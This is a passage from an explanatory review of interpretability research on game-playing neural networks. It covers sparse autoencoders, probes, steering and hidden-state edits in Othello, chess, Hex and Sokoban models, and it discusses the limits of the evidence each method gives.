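where the directions d₁ to d_m and the constant vector b are the same for every input. The coefficients f₁ to f_m change with the input and are never negative. A direction together with its coefficient is called a feature. The autoencoder computes each coefficient as a weighted sum of the entries of h, plus a constant, and sets negative results to zero. Training minimises

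‖h − ĥ‖ + λ(f₁ + … + f_m),

where ĥ is the approximation. The second term pushes most coefficients to zero, so each hidden state becomes a sum of a few directions. A position might come out as 3d₁ + 2d₇ + b, for example. To learn what d₇ stands for, a researcher then looks at the positions where f₇ is large.

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used chess and Othello to test whether such directions match anything real. The true board is known in these games, whereas nobody knows which features an autoencoder should find in ordinary text. The researchers trained more than 500 autoencoders for each game on Othello-GPT and a chess transformer of the same size, both of which receive only moves as input. Each autoencoder had 4,096 or 8,192 directions for a hidden state of 512 numbers.

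They treated each feature as a yes/no detector that fires when its coefficient exceeds a set fraction of its maximum. Their first measure, coverage, takes the F1 score of the best single feature for each fact about the board, such as a white knight on f3, and averages these scores. The second, board reconstruction, keeps only features that are right at least 95% of the time when they fire, and uses them to fill in the board in new games. The table shows the best scores for the positions of pieces and discs.

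| Directions from | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The features recover most of the board, and the scores for untrained networks show that this depends on what the networks learned. Coverage is much lower than reconstruction because a feature often fires for only some of the positions in which a fact holds. Suppose three features each fire for a different third of the positions with a knight on f3, and never for any other position. Each has an F1 score of 0.5, but together they find every such knight. A probe, by contrast, combines all of these cases into one direction because they share a label.

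This makes it hard to tell whether a direction reflects the network or the method used to find it. The single direction for "knight on f3" may exist only because a researcher chose to look for it, while the three narrower ones may result from the autoencoder's size and penalty. Reconstruction scores are also lower than the probes' scores, so the autoencoders miss some information that is linearly decodable.

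The autoencoders do support one earlier finding. Their interpretable features typically describe the board relative to the player to move, such as "my king is pinned" rather than "the white king is pinned". Nanda and colleagues had found the same in Othello-GPT after choosing new labels for their probes, whereas the autoencoders used no labels. Some chess features were also more general than piece positions, such as one that fired when a rook threatened a queen anywhere on the board.

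Many other features reflected only surface properties of the input, such as the presence of a particular token. Labels are still needed to sort the useful features from the rest, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their measures depend on what researchers think to include. *Playing Dumb* (2026) also used 93 labelled chess concepts to assess its autoencoders before using the autoencoders' features to steer a network called Maia-2.

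### Tracing a move through a chess transformer

Knowing what a feature detects doesn't establish that it affects the move, so Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this by combining sparse features with interventions in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They studied BT4, a 15-layer network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source successor to AlphaZero. BT4 plays at grandmaster level without search, and it solved 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles and 70.7% of mate-in-five puzzles in a single pass.

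Each layer of BT4 has an attention part, which moves information between squares, and a second part that processes each square separately. Lin and colleagues trained a sparse substitute for each part. The substitute predicts the part's output from its input, whereas an autoencoder reconstructs a hidden state. It uses about 30 active features per square out of 16,384. The attention features also show which square the information came from. The substitutes' explained variance is above 0.6 in every layer and lowest in the middle layers, so the features miss some of the network's computation.

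Lin and colleagues checked selected features against rules written for the board. A feature for the opponent's knights matched its rule perfectly. A feature for checkmate threats by the opponent's queen was correct 67% of the times it fired, but it fired on only 10% of the squares that fitted the rule. The rule may have been too broad, with several narrower features each covering some of those squares, as in the example of the three knight detectors.

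To test a feature's effect, they changed the residual stream by

h′ = h + α·a·w,

where a is the feature's activation and w its direction. Setting α = −1 removes the feature's contribution. They then measured the change in the probability of a move and in the activation of later features. Linking the features with the largest effects gives what they call a reasoning pathway for that move.

The main example is a position where White can checkmate at once by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 gives this move a probability of 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1% for a queen capture on d7.

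The checkmate works because White's bishop on d3 also covers h7. Three attention features carry this information from d3 to h7. Blocking that link in all three lowered the probability of checkmate only from 28.8% to 23.4%, while with α = −2 it fell to 0.7%. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to similar features in several layers, which can make up for one another. But besides removing a feature, α = −2 pushes the hidden state the opposite way, so the larger drop may partly reflect a state the network does not normally produce.

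Another test gave the network false information about Black's defence by copying a feature's activation from g7 to h7. The feature marks squares that an opposing rook protects, and it had been active on g7 but not on h7. The change lowered the probability of the queen move to 9.3% and reduced four later features that track attack and defence around h7 to zero. This response is correct, because a protected pawn on h7 would prevent the checkmate.

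The clearest result concerns White's own pawn on g2, which seems irrelevant to the checkmate. Lin and colleagues compared removing the pawn from the board with removing only the feature that detects it on that square:

| Move | Original | Pawn removed | Feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, checkmate | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| Pawn takes g7 | 35.8% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Queen takes d7 | 26.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

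The two changes have almost the same effect, which is strong evidence that BT4 uses this feature to represent the pawn. It is less certain why the pawn matters. Lin and colleagues propose that it makes White's position seem secure, so the network favours cautious play and misses the win. Their follow-up edits are consistent with this explanation, but the effects are small. Reducing a feature linked to whether White's queen is protected raised the probability of checkmate by 3.6 percentage points, compared with about 62 for removing the pawn feature.

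Over a larger set of positions, the 100 most influential features for each of BT4's top two moves overlapped by 7.1% on average, and by only 1.6% when the network strongly preferred one move. BT4 therefore seems to evaluate candidate moves largely in parallel, through separate features. In later layers, the influential features were concentrated on the squares where a move starts and ends. The information has to be there because the policy head computes each move's score from those two squares.

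This may help explain why human concepts fade in the later layers of chess networks. A concept such as king safety describes the whole position, while BT4's last layers seem to be organised around particular moves. McGrath and colleagues similarly suggested that AlphaZero's later blocks choose moves. However, AlphaZero has a different architecture, and Lin and colleagues traced only a handful of positions in detail.

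## Comparing what a network encodes with how it plays

Lin and colleagues traced BT4's moves one position at a time. A quicker way to look for signs that a network uses a concept is to set up many positions where the right move depends on that concept and count how often the network plays that move. This behavioural test needs no access to the hidden states, so researchers can compare its result with what a probe reads from them.

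The best Go programs are superhuman, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that they misjudge groups of stones that form a ring, a shape that amateurs easily learn to handle. Neither training on such positions nor switching to a transformer fixed the problem. The paper concludes that the programs fail to represent the shape, but lost games alone can't establish this, because a network could encode the ring and not use it when choosing moves.

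*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tested Li and colleagues' two Othello networks by checking whether each makes the same predictions after different openings that lead to the same board. The network trained on synthetic games did well, while the one trained on real games failed on most pairs of openings. Probes had also recovered the board more accurately from the network trained on synthetic games, but agreement across two networks is weak evidence that the board information found by probes guides the predictions.

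### Nine concepts in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a board of hexagonal cells, and the pieces never move or leave the board. Each player owns two opposite edges and wins by connecting them with an unbroken chain.

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues studied a publicly available AlphaZero-style player on a 9×9 board. It combines an eight-layer network with search. They took nine concepts from guides for human players:

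| Group | Concepts | What they mean for the player |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Bridge, crescent, trapezoid, span | The opponent can't separate these pieces |
| Edge | Edge template | The opponent can't cut this piece off from the edge |
| Ladder | Bottleneck, escape | A bottleneck stops an attack along the edge, and an escape lets it through |
| Negative | Dead cell, captured cell | Filling this cell is pointless |

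In the simplest case, the bridge, two of a player's pieces have two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one, the player fills the other and connects the pieces.

For the probes, Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards per concept by placing its pattern at different points and adding random opposing pieces. For boards without the concept, they scattered the pattern's pieces. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same way, which keeps the information but destroys the shapes. Selectivity is the difference in probe accuracy between the real and the shuffled boards. Before training, this network has no information about which cells touch, so probes should be as accurate on shuffled boards as on real ones. A clear difference therefore reflects what the network learned from Hex.

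Selectivity was high for most concepts but low for the two ladder patterns. Probes could detect these patterns easily even on shuffled boards, perhaps because ladders occur only along the edges and have fewer possible arrangements.

### Positions with only one way to win

The behavioural tests needed more care, because the player earns the same reward for a slow win as for a quick one. In one position where one move would have won immediately, the search favoured a slower winning move in most of 100 runs. A player like this may leave a bridge unfinished simply because it can still win later.

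For each helpful concept, Lovering and colleagues built 100 boards on which the player loses unless it uses the concept. In the bridge test, Black's chain is complete except for the bridge, and White threatens to complete a chain through the same gap. White plays into one of the bridge's two cells, and Black must take the other. The researchers ran the tests on versions of the player from 21 points in training.

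By the end of training, the player could use all seven helpful concepts to win. It passed a test for dead or captured cells if it avoided the pointless move of filling them during the rest of a game against itself, and it still failed 25% of these tests. The probes also did worse on these two concepts. But a wasted move doesn't affect the result once the game is decided, so filling these cells is weak evidence that the network lacks the concepts.

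Passing is not conclusive evidence that a network has a concept either, and Lovering and colleagues describe it as necessary but not sufficient. In all the forced positions, the opponent is about to complete a winning chain, so a network with one general rule for blocking such chains might pass without distinguishing a bridge from a crescent. Pass rates differed slightly between concepts, which suggests that the patterns matter, but some patterns may just make the blocking move harder to find.

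### Search before network

Search can complete a bridge just by trying out moves, so Lovering and colleagues compared the moves chosen by search with the policy head's first choices. The pass rate for search rose first. Play on the tests began to improve about halfway through training, and probe accuracy started to rise only later. They conclude that search discovers the concepts and the network then learns them, since the policy head learns to match the results of search. Play had also started to improve before the first layer's weights began to reflect which cells are adjacent.

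The probes may appear to improve later than play partly because of how Lovering and colleagues dated the start of each improvement, which was by the first 5% gain over the initial value. A probe that starts with high accuracy has less room to gain than a test that the player starts out failing, so it may reach 5% later even if both improve together. The comparison between search and the policy head doesn't have this problem, because both are measured by pass rates on the same boards.

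Each concept also came in two versions. In the short-term version, the pattern is connected to the player's edges, so using it wins the game. In the long-term version, the pattern isn't connected to them and only helps later. Probes read the short-term versions best from the final layers and the long-term versions best from the middle layers, including in networks with two or four layers. Lovering and colleagues see a similar difference in the AlphaZero results, where the best layers for reading "in check" come later than the best layers for reading material imbalance.

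Lovering and colleagues offer two explanations but test neither. Short-term concepts may take more layers to compute because they depend on more of the board, or the network may use them near the output because they determine the next move. If the second explanation is right, the layer where a concept is easiest to read would be a clue to how the network uses it.

### Matching failures board by board

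In the Hex study, Lovering and colleagues compared averages and used separate sets of boards for the probes and the behavioural tests, so they did not test whether failing to encode a concept on a given board causes the network to fail to play it. Suppose that a probe detects the bridge on 90 of 100 boards and the network completes it on 90. If the same ten boards fail both tests, encoding and play are clearly related. If no board fails both, the network completes the bridge on all ten boards where the probe misses it. Even if the failures match, the reason could be that some boards are harder, so a causal claim would also require changing the hidden state.

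Balogh and Jelasity made this kind of comparison for chess networks that receive only lists of moves. An adversary played legal moves chosen to raise the probe's error until the network replied with an illegal move. For networks trained on the three largest collections of games, at least four fifths of these illegal replies were also illegal on the board that the probe decoded, so the hidden state contained enough information to rule them out.

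Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, combined all three kinds of evidence. They studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The concepts they probed for describe what the agent will do next, such as which direction it will push a box off a given square. Early in training, they saved a version of the agent after every million training steps. As probes got better at reading these concepts, the agent also solved more extra levels when it had five steps to "think" before moving.

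General improvement during training could explain that correlation, so Bush and colleagues also changed the plan in the hidden state, and the agent usually followed the new plan. Such changes may have little effect, even for concepts that probes read accurately. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), most probes were accurate, but only edits made with the box-direction probe strongly affected the agent's actions.

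### One network at eleven ratings

What a network encodes and how well it plays tend to improve together during training, which makes them hard to separate. *Maia-2* (2024) introduced a single network that predicts the moves of human chess players at different skill levels. The network takes a rating as part of its input and imitates players of that rating, including their mistakes. It avoids the problem of separating encoding from play because changing the rating can change its play while its weights stay fixed.

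In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues gave Maia-2 the same positions at 11 rating settings, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. They fitted probes for 172 concepts. Of these, 128 are about whether the piece on a particular square has more attackers than defenders, and the others include forks, pins and open files. Guessing would be right half the time, but the probes averaged about 96% accuracy at every rating. For the average concept, the standard deviation of accuracy across ratings was only 0.57 percentage points. Probes fitted at the highest rating still scored about 93% at the lowest, so largely the same directions work at both ratings.

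Maia-2's moves changed far more. Jiao and colleagues selected 1.15 million positions where it blunders at the lowest rating but plays the best move at some higher rating and at every rating above that. On the selected positions used to test individual concepts, it found the best move 14.4% of the time in the band below 1200 and 89.4% in the 1800–1999 band. The selection exaggerates this gap because it guarantees an accuracy of zero at the lowest setting. More usefully, probes could still read the relevant concepts when the network blundered on these positions.

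Maia-2's design makes the steady probe scores less surprising. A convolutional network first processes the board without the rating. The rating enters only in the two transformer blocks that follow, where it affects how attention combines the results. The residual stream carries the board information through both blocks, so a low rating could stop the probe from detecting a pin only if the blocks overwrote that information. Probing the convolutional network's output would show how close a probe gets to 96% before the rating has any effect.

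All 172 concepts also depend only on the current board. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure planning over several moves, so Maia-2 could still encode less planning at low ratings.

### A new final layer is another probe

Jiao and colleagues then tested whether the hidden states at low ratings contain enough information to choose better moves. They froze everything except the policy head, which in Maia-2 is a single linear layer. For each of the 71 concepts with enough positions, they retrained a separate copy of this layer to output the best move. In the weakest band, accuracy rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. When they trained the new layers only on hidden states from the highest rating, accuracy still reached 80.0%, so most of the gain did not depend on training with low-rating states.

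They interpret this as evidence that Maia-2 still encodes the concepts at low ratings but uses them differently. But a retrained linear layer, like a probe, is fitted to read out information. The result shows that this information could be used to choose better moves, but it doesn't show that the original network used it.

For example, suppose the last hidden state contains two numbers, t and g. In positions where capturing an undefended piece is best, t is 1 at every rating and marks the undefended piece, while g is 1 only at high ratings. The original head plays the capture when g is 1.

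| Rating | t | g | Original head (reads g) | Retrained head (reads t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 1 | Captures | Captures |
| Low | 1 | 0 | Blunders | Captures |

A probe can read t at both ratings, and a retrained head can use t to find the capture, but the original head does not use t even when it plays the right move.

In Maia-2, as in this example, all ratings share the same linear policy head, which doesn't receive the rating separately. When a different rating changes the move, it must therefore also change something linearly readable in the hidden state, even though the 172 concepts stay almost equally easy to read. Jiao and colleagues accept that their success at the final layer does not show where Maia-2 adapts to the rating.

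*Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) describes a network whose output no longer reflected information that its hidden states still contained. After the network learned later tasks, its accuracy on the first task fell to zero. Retraining only the final layer recovered 75.7% of the original accuracy.

The choice of positions may also have made the task easier for Maia-2's new heads. Jiao and colleagues trained and tested each head on positions where its concept was present and the best move dealt with it, for example by capturing a poorly defended piece on e5. A head could do well on such positions by favouring every capture on e5.

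The new heads did worse on average than the original head on positions chosen for other concepts, in every band except the weakest. Jiao and colleagues take this as evidence that each head recovered knowledge of its own concept instead of playing better in general. But a head that tended to capture on e5 would produce the same result. Testing the heads on positions where capturing the piece is possible but wrong would help distinguish these explanations.

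### What steering adds

In a second experiment, Jiao and colleagues kept the original policy head and changed the hidden state instead. They used features from a sparse autoencoder trained on part of what the second transformer block adds to the residual stream. For each concept, they chose the features that best distinguished positions with the concept from positions without it, multiplied them by between 2 and 20, and let the network choose a move. Accuracy in the weakest band rose to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% when they amplified random features.

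This is causal evidence, because strengthening concept-related features produced better moves through the original final layer. Multiplying a feature has no effect if its value is zero, so at least some of these features must already have been active at low ratings. The experiment therefore supports the claim that, at low ratings, Maia-2 has relevant information that can influence its moves through the original weights.

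The amplification experiment provides less evidence about normal play. Jiao and colleagues chose the number of features and the size of the increase that produced the best move most often on training positions, and a twentyfold increase may create hidden states that Maia-2 would never produce by itself. A feature that correlates with a poorly defended piece on e5 may also encode the capture of that piece, in which case amplifying the feature would promote the capture directly. Weakening the same features at high ratings would test whether good play normally depends on them.

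### Which layers matter as the rating rises

Another 2026 experiment examined how the rating affects the computation itself. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman studied Maia-3, a different network that also imitates players of a chosen rating. It has eight layers, numbered 0 to 7, with 16 attention heads in each. Litman removed each head's output in turn, at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500, and measured how much the score of a chosen move changed. The average depth of these effects is

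centre of mass = Σ ℓ·m(ℓ) / Σ m(ℓ),

where m(ℓ) is the total size of the effects in layer ℓ. If the effects are 3 in layer 2 and 1 in layer 6, the centre of mass is at (2·3 + 6·1)/4 = 3. If the effect in layer 6 grows to 3, the centre moves to 4, even though layer 2 matters as much as before.

Litman first applied this measure to forks that attack the king and queen together. From the lowest rating to the highest, the centre of mass moved 0.52 to 0.88 layers deeper, depending on the forking piece, and it moved deeper with each step up in rating. The fork was Maia-3's top move in these positions at every rating, so the network produced the same move with a different balance of heads.

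The change resembled the numerical example. A head in layer 2 had a roughly constant effect, while two heads in layers 5 and 7 had four to eight times as much effect on knight forks at 2500 as at 700. At 2500, these two heads accounted for 30% of the total effect.

These results fit the idea that a rating changes which parts of a fixed network influence the move. But the centre of mass also moved 0.21 to 0.32 layers deeper for blunders that lose a piece, even as those moves became less likely, and it shifted for quiet moves too. The results therefore don't show that deeper computation means better use of concepts. Litman measured the influence of heads, whereas Jiao and colleagues measured how well probes read concepts, and they used different networks. Making both measurements on one network could show whether the heads that gain influence also carry the information that the probes read.

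### Right moves that the output overrides

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek applied a Leela Chess Zero network's own policy head to its intermediate layers instead of fitting a new readout. They collected 8,648 puzzles where an intermediate layer gave the right move but the final output did not. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, while the network's final choice was usually a quiet move. In 97.0% of the puzzles, the network's value head rated the position after the right move higher than the position after the move the network chose.

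Probes could also read the third move (the player's second) from the hidden states, with up to 79% accuracy on these puzzles, compared with 90% on puzzles the network solved. In one puzzle, cutting a single attention link that carries information about later moves lowered the probability of the right first move from 5.8% to 1.0%. The look-ahead therefore affected the output, but not enough to determine the move. So a network can use something and still fail a behavioural test for it, if other influences are stronger.

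Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play was outweighing the solution. When they shifted the hidden state to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong in this way. With the best single setting, the network also solved 519 more puzzles in a general set of 10,000, but failed 129 that it had solved before.

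## Experiments that write a concept into the hidden state

To test whether a network uses a concept that a probe can read from its hidden state, researchers edit the hidden state to change the concept's value. If the network uses the concept, its output should change in the way the concept's meaning predicts. Othello suits this test well because the rules determine the legal moves for any board, including one that the network's input doesn't describe.

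### Observing a value and setting it

Let x be the input, h the hidden state at some layer and y the output. Observation gives P(y | c = c′), the distribution of outputs over inputs where the concept happens to have the value c′. Those inputs differ from the rest in other ways too. Othello games that leave a white disc on D4, for example, have different histories from games that leave a black one there, and something else in the history could explain the network's predictions. An intervention keeps the input and replaces the hidden state:

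P(y | x, do(h := h′)).

Here "do" means the researcher sets h to h′ instead of waiting for an input that produces it. Ideally, h′ differs from h only in the concept, which changes from c to c′. The remaining layers then run as usual. If the output changes to what c′ implies, the network uses the concept at this layer.

The notation comes from Judea Pearl's work on causality. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses that work to match claims about networks to the evidence for them. Unlike a probe, an edit supports the claim that changing this layer changes the output on the kinds of input tested. It doesn't show that the edited part is the network's only mechanism, or even its usual one.

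A researcher can change the concept only by changing the numbers in h. If h′ also differs from h in some other way, that other difference may be what changes the output.

### Changing one disc in Othello-GPT

Li and colleagues ran this test on Othello-GPT, whose only input is a list of moves. Each test case starts with a partial game that leads to a board B. The researchers change the disc on one square, for example from white to black, to get an altered board B′. They feed the network the original moves and edit its hidden states until the probe decodes B′ from them. If B′ has N legal moves, they take the N next moves that the network rates highest, then count the illegal moves on this list and the legal moves missing from it.

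The two lists are equally long, so each illegal move in the network's list displaces a legal one and adds two errors to the score. If B′ has eight legal moves and the network's top eight include seven of them, the score is two errors.

Li and colleagues made the edit with their nonlinear probe, by repeating the step

h ← h − α · ∂L(p(h), B′)/∂h,

where p(h) is the probe's reading of the board, L measures how far this reading is from B′, and α sets the size of the step. Training a probe works in much the same way, except that here the probe's weights stay fixed and the hidden state changes.

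The edit applies only to the latest token. The hidden states at earlier tokens still reflect the real game, and later layers can use them through attention. In one example, the next layer changed the edited disc back to its original colour. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the edit at successive layers, and in the example the network eventually stopped reversing it. Editing five layers gave the best results.

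Nanda and colleagues replaced the gradient steps with a single addition at each layer:

h ← h + α·w,

where w is the linear probe's direction for the new label, such as "mine on D4". They compared both methods on 1,000 test cases. The table gives the average number of errors per board.

| Edit | No edit | Nonlinear probe | Linear direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
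| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Undo a flip by the latest move | 1.686 | – | 0.486 |

Without an edit, the network predicts moves for the original board, which gives about 2.7 errors when judged against the altered board. An average of 0.10 means that at most 5% of the edited boards had any errors, since errors come in pairs. The simple addition works about as well as the gradient method, so the "mine", "yours" and "empty" directions can be used both to read the board and to control the predicted moves.

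For the last row, Nanda and colleagues chose a disc that the latest move had flipped and subtracted its "flipped" direction. Othello-GPT should then choose moves as if that disc had kept its old colour. This removed about 71% of the errors, compared with 96% for changing the colour directly. Othello-GPT may compute colours only partly from the flips, and this edit leaves the other information in place.

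Li and colleagues also included 1,000 altered boards that no legal game can reach. Errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06 on these boards and from 2.68 to 0.12 on reachable ones. Othello-GPT can't have memorised the moves for boards that never occur, so it probably works out legal moves from the state of individual squares.

Edits can also show which squares matter for a particular move. Li and colleagues changed each disc in turn and recorded how much the probability of the top move fell. In the network trained on random games, the discs with the largest effects were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other discs also had large effects, as expected if it had learned to prefer good moves.

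Lee and colleagues repeated the edits with ordinary linear probes and with their own probe, which builds each direction from a square part and a label part. Edits from both probes brought the errors close to zero, even when added together to change several squares at once. For each test board, the researchers tried ten strengths per square, or 100 combinations for two squares, which made success easier than it would have been with one fixed strength. Because both probes worked equally well, the edits also don't show whether the network itself keeps squares and labels separate.

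More than one direction can produce the same successful edit. *MetaOthello* (2026) studied transformers trained on more than one set of Othello-like rules. Directions from a probe for one set of rules could edit the model's encoded board under another set almost as well as the matching directions, even when the two probes' directions were only moderately similar. One possible reason is that a push along one direction also moves the hidden state along similar directions. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, a push of length 2 along one moves the hidden state by 1 along the other.

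Researchers have not yet edited every concept they can read from Othello-GPT. *From States to Dynamics* used linear probes to distinguish legal moves from illegal ones and to tell apart three kinds of violation: playing on an occupied square, failing to trap a disc and playing out of turn. It leaves for future work whether pushing the hidden state along the probes' directions would make the network break the corresponding rule.

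### Readable boards that edits can't change

Hazineh and colleagues edited only one layer at a time. They took a position with two possible next moves, fed the network the second move, and changed the hidden state so that it encoded the board after the first. If the network uses the board at that layer, its predictions should resemble those it makes after the first move. They measured the resemblance with the cosine similarity between the two sets of move scores, averaged over 50 games.

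The edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. In the last two layers they had no visible effect, although a linear probe could still decode the board state there with 99.5% accuracy. Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the network finishes computing the board state in the middle layers and uses it there to choose moves. If so, the residual stream would still carry the board state into later layers, after the network had stopped using it.

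They found the same mismatch in a one-layer network, where a linear probe could read the board but edits barely affected the network's predictions. They concluded that shallow networks don't use the board. A network with four layers and one attention head per layer responded to edits much as the full network did.

The one-layer result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the edit comes after the only layer. Only the output step remains, and it computes each move's score essentially as a weighted sum of the hidden state. Adding "yours on D4" would therefore shift the scores in much the same way on every board, but whether that disc makes a move legal depends on the discs around it. So the edit would fail even if the layer had used the board earlier in its own computation. The same objection applies to the last layer of the full network, but not to the layer before it, because another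 layer still follows.

Editing a single layer can also fail because, as Li and colleagues noticed, later layers can restore the original board. Nanda and colleagues found that Othello-GPT's predictions changed only when they edited enough layers. They suggest that later layers may still use information written before the edit, or that the network may repair its own computation. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the residual stream to scratch paper that several layers write on and read from. Controlling the board may therefore require edits at several layers, even if it can be read from one.

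Late in the game, Othello-GPT often computes the legal moves before it has computed the full board, but edits still work. When Nanda and colleagues edited every layer on 1,000 boards after move 30, errors fell from 1.988 to 0.112. They propose that the network has several ways of computing moves, or that it makes a quick prediction in the early layers and refines it later using the board. Either explanation would fit Hazineh and colleagues' weaker late-game results, because an edit at one layer might not affect moves computed without the full board.

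### Deleting a chess piece

Karvonen ran a similar experiment on transformers trained on written chess games. For each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on its square. For example, if the network was about to move a white pawn from c2, Karvonen subtracted the direction for "my pawn on c2". The list of moves in the input stayed the same. Karvonen then sampled five moves and checked whether they were legal on a board without that piece.

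| Network | Legal with the piece removed | Legal on the real board |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, no edit | 40.5% | 99.9% |
| 16 layers, edited | 92.0% | 85.4% |
| 8 layers, no edit | 41.0% | 99.8% |
| 8 layers, edited | 90.4% | 81.8% |

The edit must have made c2 available to other pieces, because the edited 16-layer network's moves were legal 6.6 percentage points more often on the altered board than on the real one. At least 6.6% of its moves were therefore legal only because the piece was gone, such as a queen moving to c2. An edit that merely discouraged moves from c2 wouldn't produce these. That effect could still explain much of the improvement, since most illegal moves without the edit come from moving the deleted piece.

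The edits worked less well than in Othello. About 8% of the larger network's moves were still illegal on the altered board, and in one example, deleting the pawn on c2 also made the other pawns less distinct in the probe's output.

Karvonen also edited the network's estimate of the players' skill by adding or subtracting a skill vector. This vector was either the difference between the network's average hidden states in games by strong and weak players or the corresponding direction from a probe. In games that began with 20 random moves, adding the vector raised the larger network's win rate against Stockfish's lowest level from 16.7% to 43.2%. In games from the normal starting position, the win rate rose only from 69.6% to 72.3%. Karvonen suggests that random openings look like weak play, so the network keeps playing weakly unless the vector raises its skill estimate. Subtracting the vector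 cut the win rate to 11.9% in games from the normal starting position, but this is less informative because many kinds of damage would make a network play worse.

### Attacking the decoded board

Balogh and Jelasity reached a more negative conclusion about chess networks without editing any hidden states. The adversary described earlier tried to provoke illegal replies by raising the board probe's error. If the network relied on the board that the probe decodes, raising this error should also lead to illegal replies. They also tested an adversary that chose the move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply.

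An attack that aimed directly for illegal replies succeeded in 97.2% of games against a network trained on 10 million random games. An attack on the decoded board succeeded in 54.1%, less often than playing random moves (67.3%). Training networks to report the board alongside the next move made little difference to how well they resisted attack.

Balogh and Jelasity then compared two gradients at the last layer. One gradient shows how the hidden state would have to change to improve the board reading, and the other shows how it would have to change to improve the next-move prediction. The two were almost at right angles in all 24 networks, with average cosine similarities of at most 0.034. Balogh and Jelasity concluded that in most of the networks the decoded board has no causal role in choosing the move.

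That goes further than the evidence, because their probes read only the last layer. A network could use the board in its middle layers to work out the legal moves, then represent those moves along separate directions for output. The gradients in the last layer would then be at right angles even though the board had determined the moves. Hazineh and colleagues' failed edits in the last layers fit this account, and Karvonen's successful deletions show that board information can affect the moves in similar networks.

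### States the network never reaches

Karvonen found that adding too much of the skill vector made the network produce illegal moves and random characters. An edit may also produce the expected output through a computation that the network never performs on real inputs, which is a greater concern because it is harder to notice.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of how even modest edits can create unusual states. Suppose each natural hidden state consists of two numbers, and together these states fill a circle of radius r around the origin. Combining the first number of the state (r, 0) with the second number of the state (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the circle, at a distance of r√2 from the centre, although each of its numbers occurs in natural states.

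An edit that gives the hidden state values it never takes on real inputs is harmless if the later layers ignore the change, but it can mislead researchers if it activates a pathway that real inputs never use. Suppose a number h₂ always lies between 0 and 3 on real inputs, and a later unit computes max(0, h₂ − 5), so the unit always outputs 0 on those inputs. If an edit pushes h₂ to 8, the unit outputs 3, which may lead the network to produce the answer the researcher expected.

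As a precaution, researchers can compare edited states with natural ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that its edits changed the length of the hidden state by no more than 10% and kept its cosine similarity to the original above 0.99. Researchers can also change the path an edit takes. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares pushing a state in a straight line with moving it along a curved surface fitted to natural states. If natural states lay on the rim of a circle, a straight push from one side to the other would pass through the empty middle, while the curved path would follow the rim.

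Even keeping an edited state close to natural ones doesn't guarantee that the edit works through the model's usual mechanism. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models and made sure the pathways were inactive on every test prompt. They then edited hidden states to change an answer, such as "he" to "she", and switched the pathways off to see which successful edits had depended on them.

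On the pronoun task, distance from the nearest natural states did worse than chance at detecting these misleading edits, which tended to lie closer to natural states than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen scored the measure by how often a randomly chosen edit that relied on a planted pathway lay further from the natural states than a successful edit that didn't. The scores were between 0.21 and 0.46, where guessing would give 0.5.

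A better test limited the activity of later neurons to the range seen on real inputs with the same answer and measured how much of the edit's effect disappeared. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range. On the three larger models, it scored 0.39 to 0.70 when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of their activity was unusual.

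The danger is greatest when researchers search for whatever direction produces the desired output. On the pronoun task, Liu and Chen found that 81% to 100% of the successful edits found this way relied mainly on planted pathways when those pathways were visible in individual neurons. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits showed signs of relying on unusual activity in later neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one kind of edit, found by a search that excluded the genuine direction.

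The Othello and chess directions are less exposed to this problem because they come from probes fitted to read the board, not from a search for edits that work. The experiments with unreachable Othello boards also show that an unusual state can still produce the right response. But researchers choose the strength of the push by its effect, so these experiments don't avoid the problem completely.

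### Whether later steps use the new value

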